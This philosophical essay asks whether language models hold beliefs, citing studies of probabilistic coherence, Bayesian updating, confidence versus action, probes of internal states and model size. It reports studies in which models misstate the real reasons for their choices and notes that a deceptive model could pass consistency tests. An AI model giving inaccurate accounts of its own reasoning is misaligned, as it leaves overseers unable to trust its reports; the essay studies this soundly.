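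Suppose a bookmaker sells two tickets, one that pays £1 if the bridge opens and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A model that gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45, and bets accordingly, will pay 70p for the first ticket and 45p for the second. It will spend £1.15 and get £1 back, so it loses 15p whatever happens. If its probabilities had been 0.70 and 0.20, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from it for 90p and collected £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Probabilities that obey the rules of probability theory are coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against a model that bets according to them.

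The sure loss shows that the model is irrational, but not that it has no beliefs. The bookmaker made money by attributing two degrees of belief to the model and correctly predicting that it would act on them.

People's probabilities conflict too. Anyone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller would also pay more for a ticket that wins only if she is both than for one that wins if she is a bank teller. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability, and that their deviations resembled people's. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from people or models, and think people are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. If probabilities that total 1.15 ruled out belief in a model, they would also rule out belief in many of us. But the comparison with people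 only justifies tolerating conflicts of about the same size. Attributing belief to a model that gave 0.95 to both claims about the bridge would need a different defence.

### Dutch books and changes of mind

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) elicited Dutch books from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5, using ten forecasting scenarios for each of three kinds of incoherence. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged nearly all of Poddar's syllogisms correctly, so a model can apply logic well to an argument it is given and still give incoherent probabilities.

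Well-calibrated probabilities can still be incoherent. A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims to which it gives 0.7 turn out true about 70 per cent of the time. On a list where half the claims are true, a forecaster that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly calibrated. But it also gives 0.5 to each of three candidates for a job only one can get, so its probabilities add up to 1.5. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, report that widely used ways of measuring a model's confidence look well calibrated but systematically break the conditions for coherent belief.

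Coherence also governs how probabilities should change with new evidence. Suppose the odds that a defendant is guilty are 1 to 4. A fingerprint is 20 times as likely if he is guilty, and his nervous manner is 1.5 times as likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by each figure, so the fingerprint raises the probability of guilt from 0.20 to 0.83, and the nervousness raises it to 0.88. The order makes no difference, and evidence that points towards guilt, however weak, should never lower the probability. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict as evidence arrived over three rounds. They came fairly close to Bayes' theorem by default, but when weak evidence followed strong evidence, their probability of conviction fell sharply. Telling them to follow Bayes' theorem didn't remove the deviations. People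 make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

A subtler requirement is that a forecaster shouldn't expect its own estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose a model gives a bent coin a 0.60 chance of landing heads. Seeing heads might raise its estimate to 0.62, and seeing tails might lower it to 0.57. Weighted by how likely each result is, the new estimates average 0.60 (0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.57). If they averaged 0.65, the model should have given 0.65 at the start. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models broke this rule in 2024 experiments with simple random processes.

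Updating can also get worse as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through repeated games and compared the changes in its internal states with those Bayes' theorem required. Early changes were about the right size, but later ones were too small. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested updating by having models play twenty questions about 40 animals and choose experiments to identify proteins in an invented laboratory. It ran three of its five models both with and without reasoning. This comparison is useful because a bounded believer that has the evidence but can't combine it all at once should update better when it can reason first.

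### Stated confidence and what the model does

A model's stated probabilities could be perfectly coherent and still have no effect on anything else it does. For example, a model might give an answer a probability of 60 per cent and then act as if that answer were certain.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining earns nothing. Answering is better than declining only if the model is more than 90 per cent sure. At 60 per cent, the expected result of answering is a loss of 3 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but failed to use it to reduce their losses, even when the penalties were severe. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments. Models' actions often contradicted the confidence they had stated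 separately when they bet on prediction markets, decided whether to call a tool, or responded to a user who challenged their answers. When a user challenges an answer, a consistent model should give it up more readily if its confidence is 0.4 than if it is 0.8.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts that paid only if they completed a task, and asked how likely they were to succeed. Here, by contrast, the models' decisions to accept or decline were approximately rational given their own estimates, whether or not those estimates were accurate.

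Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues argue that training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, so a model may have a strong habit of answering questions and no comparable habit of accepting contracts. A model may also have goals other than scoring points. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specified. Just as Ana may stay at her desk because she no longer wants the prescription, a model that ignores a penalty may have the belief but not care about the score.

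Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that don't depend on the model's preferences. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and illness in children with fever or persistent crying. For 200 cases of each kind, the model gave the probability of the condition in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

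If the reported probability contains everything the model believes about whether a patient is ill, then anyone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the model's decision. But if the model reports 0.3 for a hundred patients, and half of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill but only a fifth of the others do, its decision contains information that the probability left out. Decisions contained such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, but only by about 5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

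The other test requires the model to lean more towards the decisions that suit an ill patient as its reported probability of illness rises. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were consistent with a weaker version of the requirement, which allows the choices to stay the same over some ranges of probability. Only Llama on children with fever violated the requirement outright.

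Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent who really holds the reported probabilities. They say a pass means only that the tests have not refuted the report, since a model capable of deception could pass too. A model can also fail merely because it rounds its probabilities. Suppose its belief is 0.34 for one patient and 0.26 for another, and it reports both as 0.3. It will be more likely to diagnose the first patient, who is also more likely to be ill, so its decisions will reveal more than its reports about who is ill, even though both come from the same beliefs. Rounding may explain the small failures of the stronger models.

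Another test was whether each model's overall probability of illness matched the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients. The models usually did much worse at this than a simple statistical program, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. So a model's choices can follow its stated beliefs quite closely even when those beliefs don't obey the rules of probability, as is presumably true of most doctors.

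### Stated and actual reasons

A model can also misstate the reason for its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked small models from four families to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each option was better on at least one attribute. The models also had to name the most important attribute.

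The researchers used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4 per cent of the time. The attribute that the model named matched the one indicated by the weights only 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for naming one of the four at random. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border.

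Some mismatches mean little, because two attributes may matter almost equally. The model's answer disagreed with the weights 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11 per cent of the time where they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni then deleted one attribute from the problem in 314 cases of disagreement. The model's choice changed in 59 per cent of cases when they deleted the attribute with the highest weight, and in 36 per cent when they deleted the one the model had named. The weights were therefore a better guide than the model's answers to which attributes affected its choices.

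People also misjudge why they make choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair furthest to the right, roughly four times as many as chose the pair furthest to the left, but none gave position as a reason. The conclusion was that the shoppers were poor judges of why they had chosen, and nobody concluded that they had no beliefs about stockings. Freedman and Toni say that their models have at most a weak, "superficial" kind of belief, following Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on patterns in outward behaviour. But a weight on safety is closer to a desire than a belief. The models' predictable use of the ratings they were given is better evidence of belief.

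### Coherence as a condition of belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because he breaks norms of rationality that apply to him, while a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it. They argue that whether an incoherent model is irrational or arational depends on how its developers trained it.

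One argument starts from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a chef. Pre-training adjusts a model's internal states to predict text. A state that represents the world falsely but predicts the text well does what pre-training shaped it to do, so truth is not its standard and it isn't a belief. The text is also full of contradictions, so there is no reason to demand consistency from a model trained to match it. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, which makes truth part of what the internal states are for and allows them to be beliefs. Since the world contains no contradictions, states whose standard is truth should be consistent.

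The same aim supports coherent probabilities. In the bridge example, we can measure inaccuracy by squaring each probability's distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and adding the squares. The model's probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45 score 0.2925 if the bridge opens and 0.7925 if it doesn't. Probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 would score 0.28125 and 0.78125, so they are more accurate either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

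All this needs some way to say how strongly a model believes a claim, which is its credence. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, not claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of all the ways it might agree with the total for all the ways it might disagree:

credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree)

A model's credence in a claim can be defined as the probability that it agrees when asked, divided by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If it agrees with probability 0.42, disagrees with probability 0.28, and otherwise gives replies such as "I can't discuss that", its credence is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.6. The definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1, so a model can have credences and be incoherent. It captures only what a model reveals when asked, and Hofweber and colleagues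 accept that it would fail for a model that lies.

They also think it is hard to test a chatbot for rationality, because one that contradicts itself may be breaking a norm that post-training introduced or accurately reproducing contradictions in its training text. To separate these possibilities, they and others trained a model from scratch on text whose inconsistency they could control. The model's probabilities seemed to track the amount of inconsistency in the text, but when the model was later modified, its beliefs changed in ways that fell far short of what Bayes' theorem requires. They doubt that norms for updating apply to present models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception. On that view, the models that mishandled weak evidence in the mock trials weren't being irrational. This seems too lenient, since the models did use the evidence in the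 prompt, but used it badly.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject inferring what a model's states are from what its training rewarded, and this inference comes close to the redescription fallacy. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, but people still track the truth about many things because it helps, and a base model might do so too. Whether it does depends on its internal workings, which Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are meant to assess.

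They recommend looking inside the model because the usual way to measure how strongly a person believes something is to offer bets for money, and a model can't be paid. Each of their conditions is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. A probe can be accurate without detecting belief, because accuracy has to be tested on settled facts, which are also widely accepted and easy to look up. The early probes that failed on negated statements had scored over 80 per cent on statements without negations. Coherence is also easy to achieve without belief, since the claims that most people accept may be just as consistent as the true ones.

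Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against the four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained simple probes on the models' internal activity, including the activity of single attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

| Condition | What it asks of an internal state | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It mostly tracks the truth | Strong in large models |
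| Use | It affects what the model does | Pushing activity along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour |
| Coherence | It fits logically with the model's other states | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Consistent across subjects if the probes had learned from varied data |

They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. The conditions come in degrees and have no set threshold, so "moderate" coherence doesn't settle the matter, though people would also be only moderately coherent. Other evidence on uniformity is less favourable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such probes were reliable mainly for recalled facts, and broke down when the model had to work out whether a statement was true. A probe might then detect a belief that Paris is in France but miss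 a belief about the total of a bill. Friedman and Duede think methods of this kind are too fragile unless behaviour backs them up, so tests like Yamin's are a useful check.

### Where a conflict comes from

The model that gave probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45 about the bridge may have no belief about it, a belief it reports inaccurately, or a belief that changes with the wording of the question.

If the model has no belief, it is making up each number, as DeepSeek-V3 made up dates for a stranger's birthday. The numbers should then vary when someone repeats the question, and the model's bets should not follow any of them. Belief attribution would fail on this question only, and the failure would be harmless if the model had no information about the bridge.

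If the model reports its belief badly, its actions should be more coherent than its reports. Suppose it will pay 60p but not 65p for the ticket on the bridge opening, and 35p but not 40p for the other. Its bets fit a coherent belief of about 0.62, and only its reports are wrong. Yamin's result that decisions contain information missing from the reports is a mild case of this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one cause, that a model's stated confidence partly expresses how ready it is to stand by an answer. Bad reporting is a reason to distrust a model's reports about itself, but not to deny that it has the belief.

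If a model's belief shifts with the wording of a question, its answers to each wording should still be steady. The model would say about 0.70 whenever someone asks whether the bridge will open and about 0.45 whenever someone asks whether it will fail to open, and would bet accordingly. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the same probabilities again after telling them that they would be scored on accuracy. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers only repeated the question, but Llama's changed much more. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that such effects are much less common in the most capable models.

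A model's beliefs can also shift over the course of a conversation. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from problem-solving ability by using multiple-choice questions in which any option is correct. A test of this sort might let a model choose which of several guests arrived first, then check whether its later answers fit that choice. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical errors. A model can therefore keep to a view while reasoning badly from it, as a bounded believer does.

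When a model's probability depends on how the question is worded, "the model believes the bridge will open" is too simple, but a vaguer description often still holds. An answer of 0.45 to the negative question implies a probability of 0.55 that the bridge will open, so on both wordings the model treats opening as more likely than not. That belief would predict which ticket the model prefers at equal prices, but not whether it would pay 65p for one. If the answers implied 0.70 on one wording and 0.20 on the other, even the vaguer description would fail, and we could say only how the model responds to each question.

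## Comparisons across model size, generation and reasoning training

To learn whether language models in general are becoming more coherent, researchers have to ask many models the same questions, because one model's conflicting answers about a bridge can't show this. They also need enough answers from each model to tell a steady view from chance agreement. The economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder did this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

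### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social-science experiment and judged whether one group's average result would be higher than the other's.

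Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the disease, the werewolf or the result was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three, and each set put one choice in three ways:

- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy person.
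- Accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not.

Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three if the chance of disease is above 20 per cent, and no to all three if it is below.

If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single hidden number should lie behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call it z and let it run from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no prompt they assume

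ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where p is the chance that the model says yes. In words, the log-odds of a yes rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the belief. The number β measures how sharply the decision responds to the belief, and α and β together fix the point at which the model is as likely to say yes as no. If that point is 0.2 and β is 4, a model will screen about 90 per cent of the patients for whom z is 0.3, and 4 per cent of those for whom it is 0.1. If β is 1, the figures are 63 and 31 per cent. For the prompt that asks for a probability, the formula expects the model's answers to scatter around z itself.

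Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, the exercise would be uninformative, because a number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers.

They estimated α and β for each prompt from most of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. For each of these, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, which is how often the formula gave a patient the model chose to screen a higher chance of screening than a patient it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

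The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weak ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden variable or allowing nonlinear relationships did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to one simple request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Other experiments found that a model's stated confidence can mislead, but in these tests it predicted the strongest models' decisions well.

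Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula in new settings by fitting it to two of the three subjects, or two of the three ways of presenting a choice, and predicting decisions in the third. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but got significantly worse for weaker ones. An interpreter of a weak model therefore needs a separate allowance for each setting, which is close to adding a special belief to explain each mistake.

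Weaker models also switched from no to yes at different points depending on how the prompt framed the choice. They often needed a higher probability of disease to accept the bet than to recommend the equivalent screening. A cautious person might do the same, so Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational. The strongest models showed little of this effect and switched close to the points the prompts specified.

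The paper is somewhat mixed on whether the weaker models have beliefs. It suggests at one point that even they can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, because their answers vary together as the hidden number changes. But its discussion says that it is not necessarily useful to view early models as having beliefs. The scores fall gradually from the best model to the worst, so both remarks may be fair, and the study doesn't identify a score at which belief begins.

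### What the hidden number leaves out

A high score shows that a model's answers about one yes-or-no question are consistent with each other, but not that they are consistent with its answers to other questions. In one of the Werewolf cases, the model takes the perspective of Alex, a player who knows that he is not a werewolf and that two of the other six survivors are. The probabilities it gives for each of those six being a werewolf should add up to 2. A model that gave each of them 0.9, and voted and bet accordingly, could score perfectly even though its probabilities add up to 5.4.

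Some systems that few people would call believers also pass the test easily. If a hospital's risk calculator turns age, blood pressure and weight into a probability and recommends screening above a threshold, its recommendations would be almost perfectly predictable from that one number. On Dennett's view, that may be enough to treat the calculator as having a very simple belief about each patient. A language model has a better claim to beliefs because it is similarly predictable on subjects as different as werewolves and survey experiments. This breadth therefore matters more to the argument than a few hundredths of concordance.

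The study tested only single decisions, with no new evidence afterwards. Two people might both think a bent coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, one after seeing 3 heads in 5 tosses and the other after 300 in 500. They would take the same bets today, but after ten more heads in a row, the observed share of heads would be 0.87 for the first and 0.61 for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a difference of this kind within language models. When a model had been told a rate, no amount of evidence changed its answer to one question, while in its answer to another the rate had the same weight as 54 observations. Smolin and Wilder's formula would treat two such beliefs as the same.

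The comparison between models also has weaknesses. The nine models came from several companies and differed in age, training data and training method as well as size. Only Gemma 3, with versions of 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and GPT-5.6, with Luna and Terra, supplied more than one model. Smolin and Wilder also dropped every case in which they couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers. This hardly affected most models, but it left Llama 3.1 70B with only 63 per cent of its Werewolf cases. The study therefore gives good evidence that better models are more coherent in this sense, but much less evidence about why.

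### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that larger and more capable models are often less coherent. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. If the right answer is C, a model that always picks B has an error that is all bias, while a model that picks A, B and D about equally often has an error that is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

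The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using examination questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Within the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, because systematic error fell faster than random error, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

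Incoherence, defined as the random share of a model's error, can rise while the random error itself falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is random, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is random. Incoherence is then 25 per cent for the small model and 60 per cent for the large one, although the large model's answers vary less. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same complaint and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. According to another post, *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, the "Hot Mess" paper's author has since suggested a narrower name, along the lines of consistency of errors across samples.

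Under that narrower name, the result doesn't threaten belief attribution and even helps with it. As with the invented birthdays, an error that changes from run to run is a poor candidate for a false belief. If the errors that remain in a larger model are mostly random, it has fewer firm false beliefs about these subjects than a smaller model, and more of its failures come on questions where it has no settled view. Good students' remaining mistakes also tend to come on questions where they had to guess.

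The two studies also measure different things. Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's answers to different prompts about a case agree, whether or not they are right. Hägele and colleagues measure only how far answers are from the truth and how much of that error is systematic. A model could do well on the first measure and have mostly random errors on the second.

### Reasoning for longer

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that the random share of a model's error grew as it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions make models reason for longer, so the team also compared runs on the same question. Errors were more random in the half of the runs with longer reasoning, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

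This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may justify only one or two of the options in a question, while a long one could justify any of them. The incoherence would then come from the question. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) offers some independent evidence that longer reasoning is a sign that a question leaves room for disagreement. It found that Gemini 3 tended to reason for longer about items on which people's judgements varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. A model may also reason for longer because it is stuck.

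The result changes when researchers set the reasoning length themselves. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, the random share of error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models with and without written working. It asked them to compare two things by some quantity, such as length, and to give the quantity for each. A model might say that one river is 900 kilometres long and another 700, and then choose the second as the longer. Such conflicts should almost vanish if Qwen3 models write down both numbers and compare them. Written working did make the models more accurate and more consistent with their own numbers, but conflicts remained. In many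 of the samples that the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it, as people do when they rationalise their choices.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models a harder test of consistency. Suppose a model reads a news source's past record and gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful. It also gives the latest report a 0.8 chance of being true if the source is careful and a 0.5 chance if not. It should then give the report a probability of 0.71 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). If it gives 0.60 when asked directly, its answers conflict. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, and asked some in three wordings to distinguish persistent conflicts from intermittent ones.

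The table gives the size of the conflicts in log-odds. Near a probability of 50 per cent, 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average conflict | Part that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
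| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent part can exceed the average because Potash's method gives large conflicts more weight. It was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini had the same average, but most of GLM's conflicts changed with the wording. Averaging answers to reworded questions would therefore remove much of GLM's conflict but leave most of Gemini's.

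The two most coherent models reasoned the least. Potash also found no link between reasoning length and coherence when one model answered the same question in different wordings. Comparisons between models are less reliable because he ran some at higher effort settings than others. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 come from the same company and ran at the same setting, and the smaller Haiku's average conflict was about three times that of Opus.

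### Three explanations of the trend

Training on similar problems could make a model look coherent. Textbooks on decision-making are full of problems about bets, thresholds and costs of error, and a developer can reward consistent probabilities directly. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a family of models built to give well-calibrated decisions. With reasoning switched off, the smallest model's probabilities for all the possible answers added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.25 on average. For the model with 27 billion weights, the average difference was only 0.04. Because the developers were aiming for good probabilities, this effect of size may not appear in models trained for other purposes.

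Smolin and Wilder's tests in new settings don't rule out that the consistency comes from practice. The settings were new to their formula, but a language model may have seen thousands of similar bets in training. A better test would use a kind of decision that textbooks don't discuss. Even consistency learned through practice can reflect belief. Doctors learn through training to act consistently on their estimates, and the estimates are still their own. Practice would count against belief only if the consistency disappeared outside familiar formats.

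The second explanation is the amount of computation per answer. All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to reason first, so a strong model could have worked out the patient's risk from scratch 16 times and got nearly the same result each time, without having any prior view of it. But if extra computation were the main cause, models that write more should be more coherent, and Potash's results don't fit that. Reasoning budgets and written working had real but modest effects, and *StartLux-Decision* found the improvement with size in models that answered in a single pass, though a larger network does more computation in each pass.

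The third explanation is that better models really combine more of their information before they answer. Some of Potash's results support this. When a prompt stated every probability and had no linked claims to combine, the average conflict was close to zero for all seven models. It was largest when the model had to judge the reliability of sources from descriptions such as "usually" and then combine several linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On a simpler task with equally vague wording, finding one of three faults, the same two models had conflicts of only 0.08 and 0.11. This pattern fits a bounded believer, which should make more mistakes when it has more to combine. DeepSeek is an exception, because its persistent conflicts were larger when the prompt gave every number.

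Comparing finished products can't separate these explanations, because a company that releases a larger model usually changes its training as well. A cleaner experiment would take one base model, give reasoning training to one copy and ordinary post-training to another, and run both on Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts with the same limit on written steps. If the copy with reasoning training still did better when neither could write any steps, the training would have changed how the network combines information and not just how much it writes.

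### One believer or several

Smolin and Wilder ran each of their 16 prompts in a new run. If the beliefs belong to the model's weights, the agreement between the answers is one believer's coherence. If each run is a separate believer, 16 believers are agreeing about a case they have all just read, as 16 doctors might. Putting all the prompts in one conversation wouldn't solve this problem, because the model could then copy its earlier answers.

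The researchers tested an intermediate approach with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each subject, a model wrote five separate lines of reasoning without giving a number. The researchers then continued each line five times and asked for a probability. About half of the variance in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. If its answers typically spread by 10 percentage points, knowing the line would reduce the spread to about 7 (10 × √0.5).

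The half refers only to variation between answers to the same case. It excludes the more ordinary variation in the probabilities a model gives to different patients. In a further test, answers that followed one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions that followed another, but answers from the same line of reasoning as the decision usually predicted it better, sometimes by a wide margin. Smolin and Wilder infer that the beliefs of individual runs are sometimes worth distinguishing from those of the model. They ran this test on only two models, neither of them among the strongest, so the conclusion may be less true of the models that scored best.

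In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. *are llms persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with his example of an Amazon shopping cart, which we can keep using although it has no single machine of its own. Beckmann and Butlin report that his reasons for rejecting the model include that it doesn't change during a conversation and that it behaves too differently across contexts.

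Beckmann and Butlin add an argument from how the network works. While a model writes, it keeps internal records of the earlier text and uses them at every word. When Claude had to rhyme a line with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state for "rabbit" was active before the new line began and guided the words leading up to the rhyme. These records belong to one conversation and hold information that the transcript doesn't, which is a good reason to treat a run as more than a series of separate replies.

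But Beckmann and Butlin don't think the case for the single run is conclusive. Another of their candidates for the mind is the set of mechanisms in the weights that produces a stable character, such as the helpful assistant. On this view, one mind is active in every conversation in which the model is being that character. If two users told it incompatible things about the news, it could believe both a claim and its denial. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the difference.

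That defence doesn't cover the branching experiment. The runs that disagreed about a patient had read the same profile and question, and diverged only because of random word choices. The better comparison is a doctor who reads the same scan on Monday and on Friday and reaches different conclusions. We would say she is one doctor with unsteady judgement. We can also describe the weights this way, but then they only tend towards a belief about that patient and don't hold a definite one. If each run is a believer, each holds a definite belief, but the next user who asks will be talking to a different believer.

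Whether it works better to attribute a belief to the weights or to a single run probably depends on what the belief is about. A belief that comes from training should turn up in every run. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training a model on the reactions that would follow from one core belief changed much more than those reactions, and that the change carried over to other roles and to behaviour. The best way to predict such a model is to attribute the belief to its weights. A judgement about whether Jamie is a werewolf comes from one run's reasoning, so to predict what that run will do next, we need to know what it has written.

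Treating runs as separate believers also removes only some of the inconsistency. If a model's answers about a news report scatter from run to run, no single run has to contradict itself. But Potash's persistent conflicts survived rewording. Suppose nearly every run says 0.60 when asked directly, and nearly every run asked about the parts gives numbers that imply 0.71. Then a typical run would have given either answer, depending on which question came first. That run is disposed to contradict itself even if nobody asks it both questions, so the conflict remains whether we count the model or each run as the believer.
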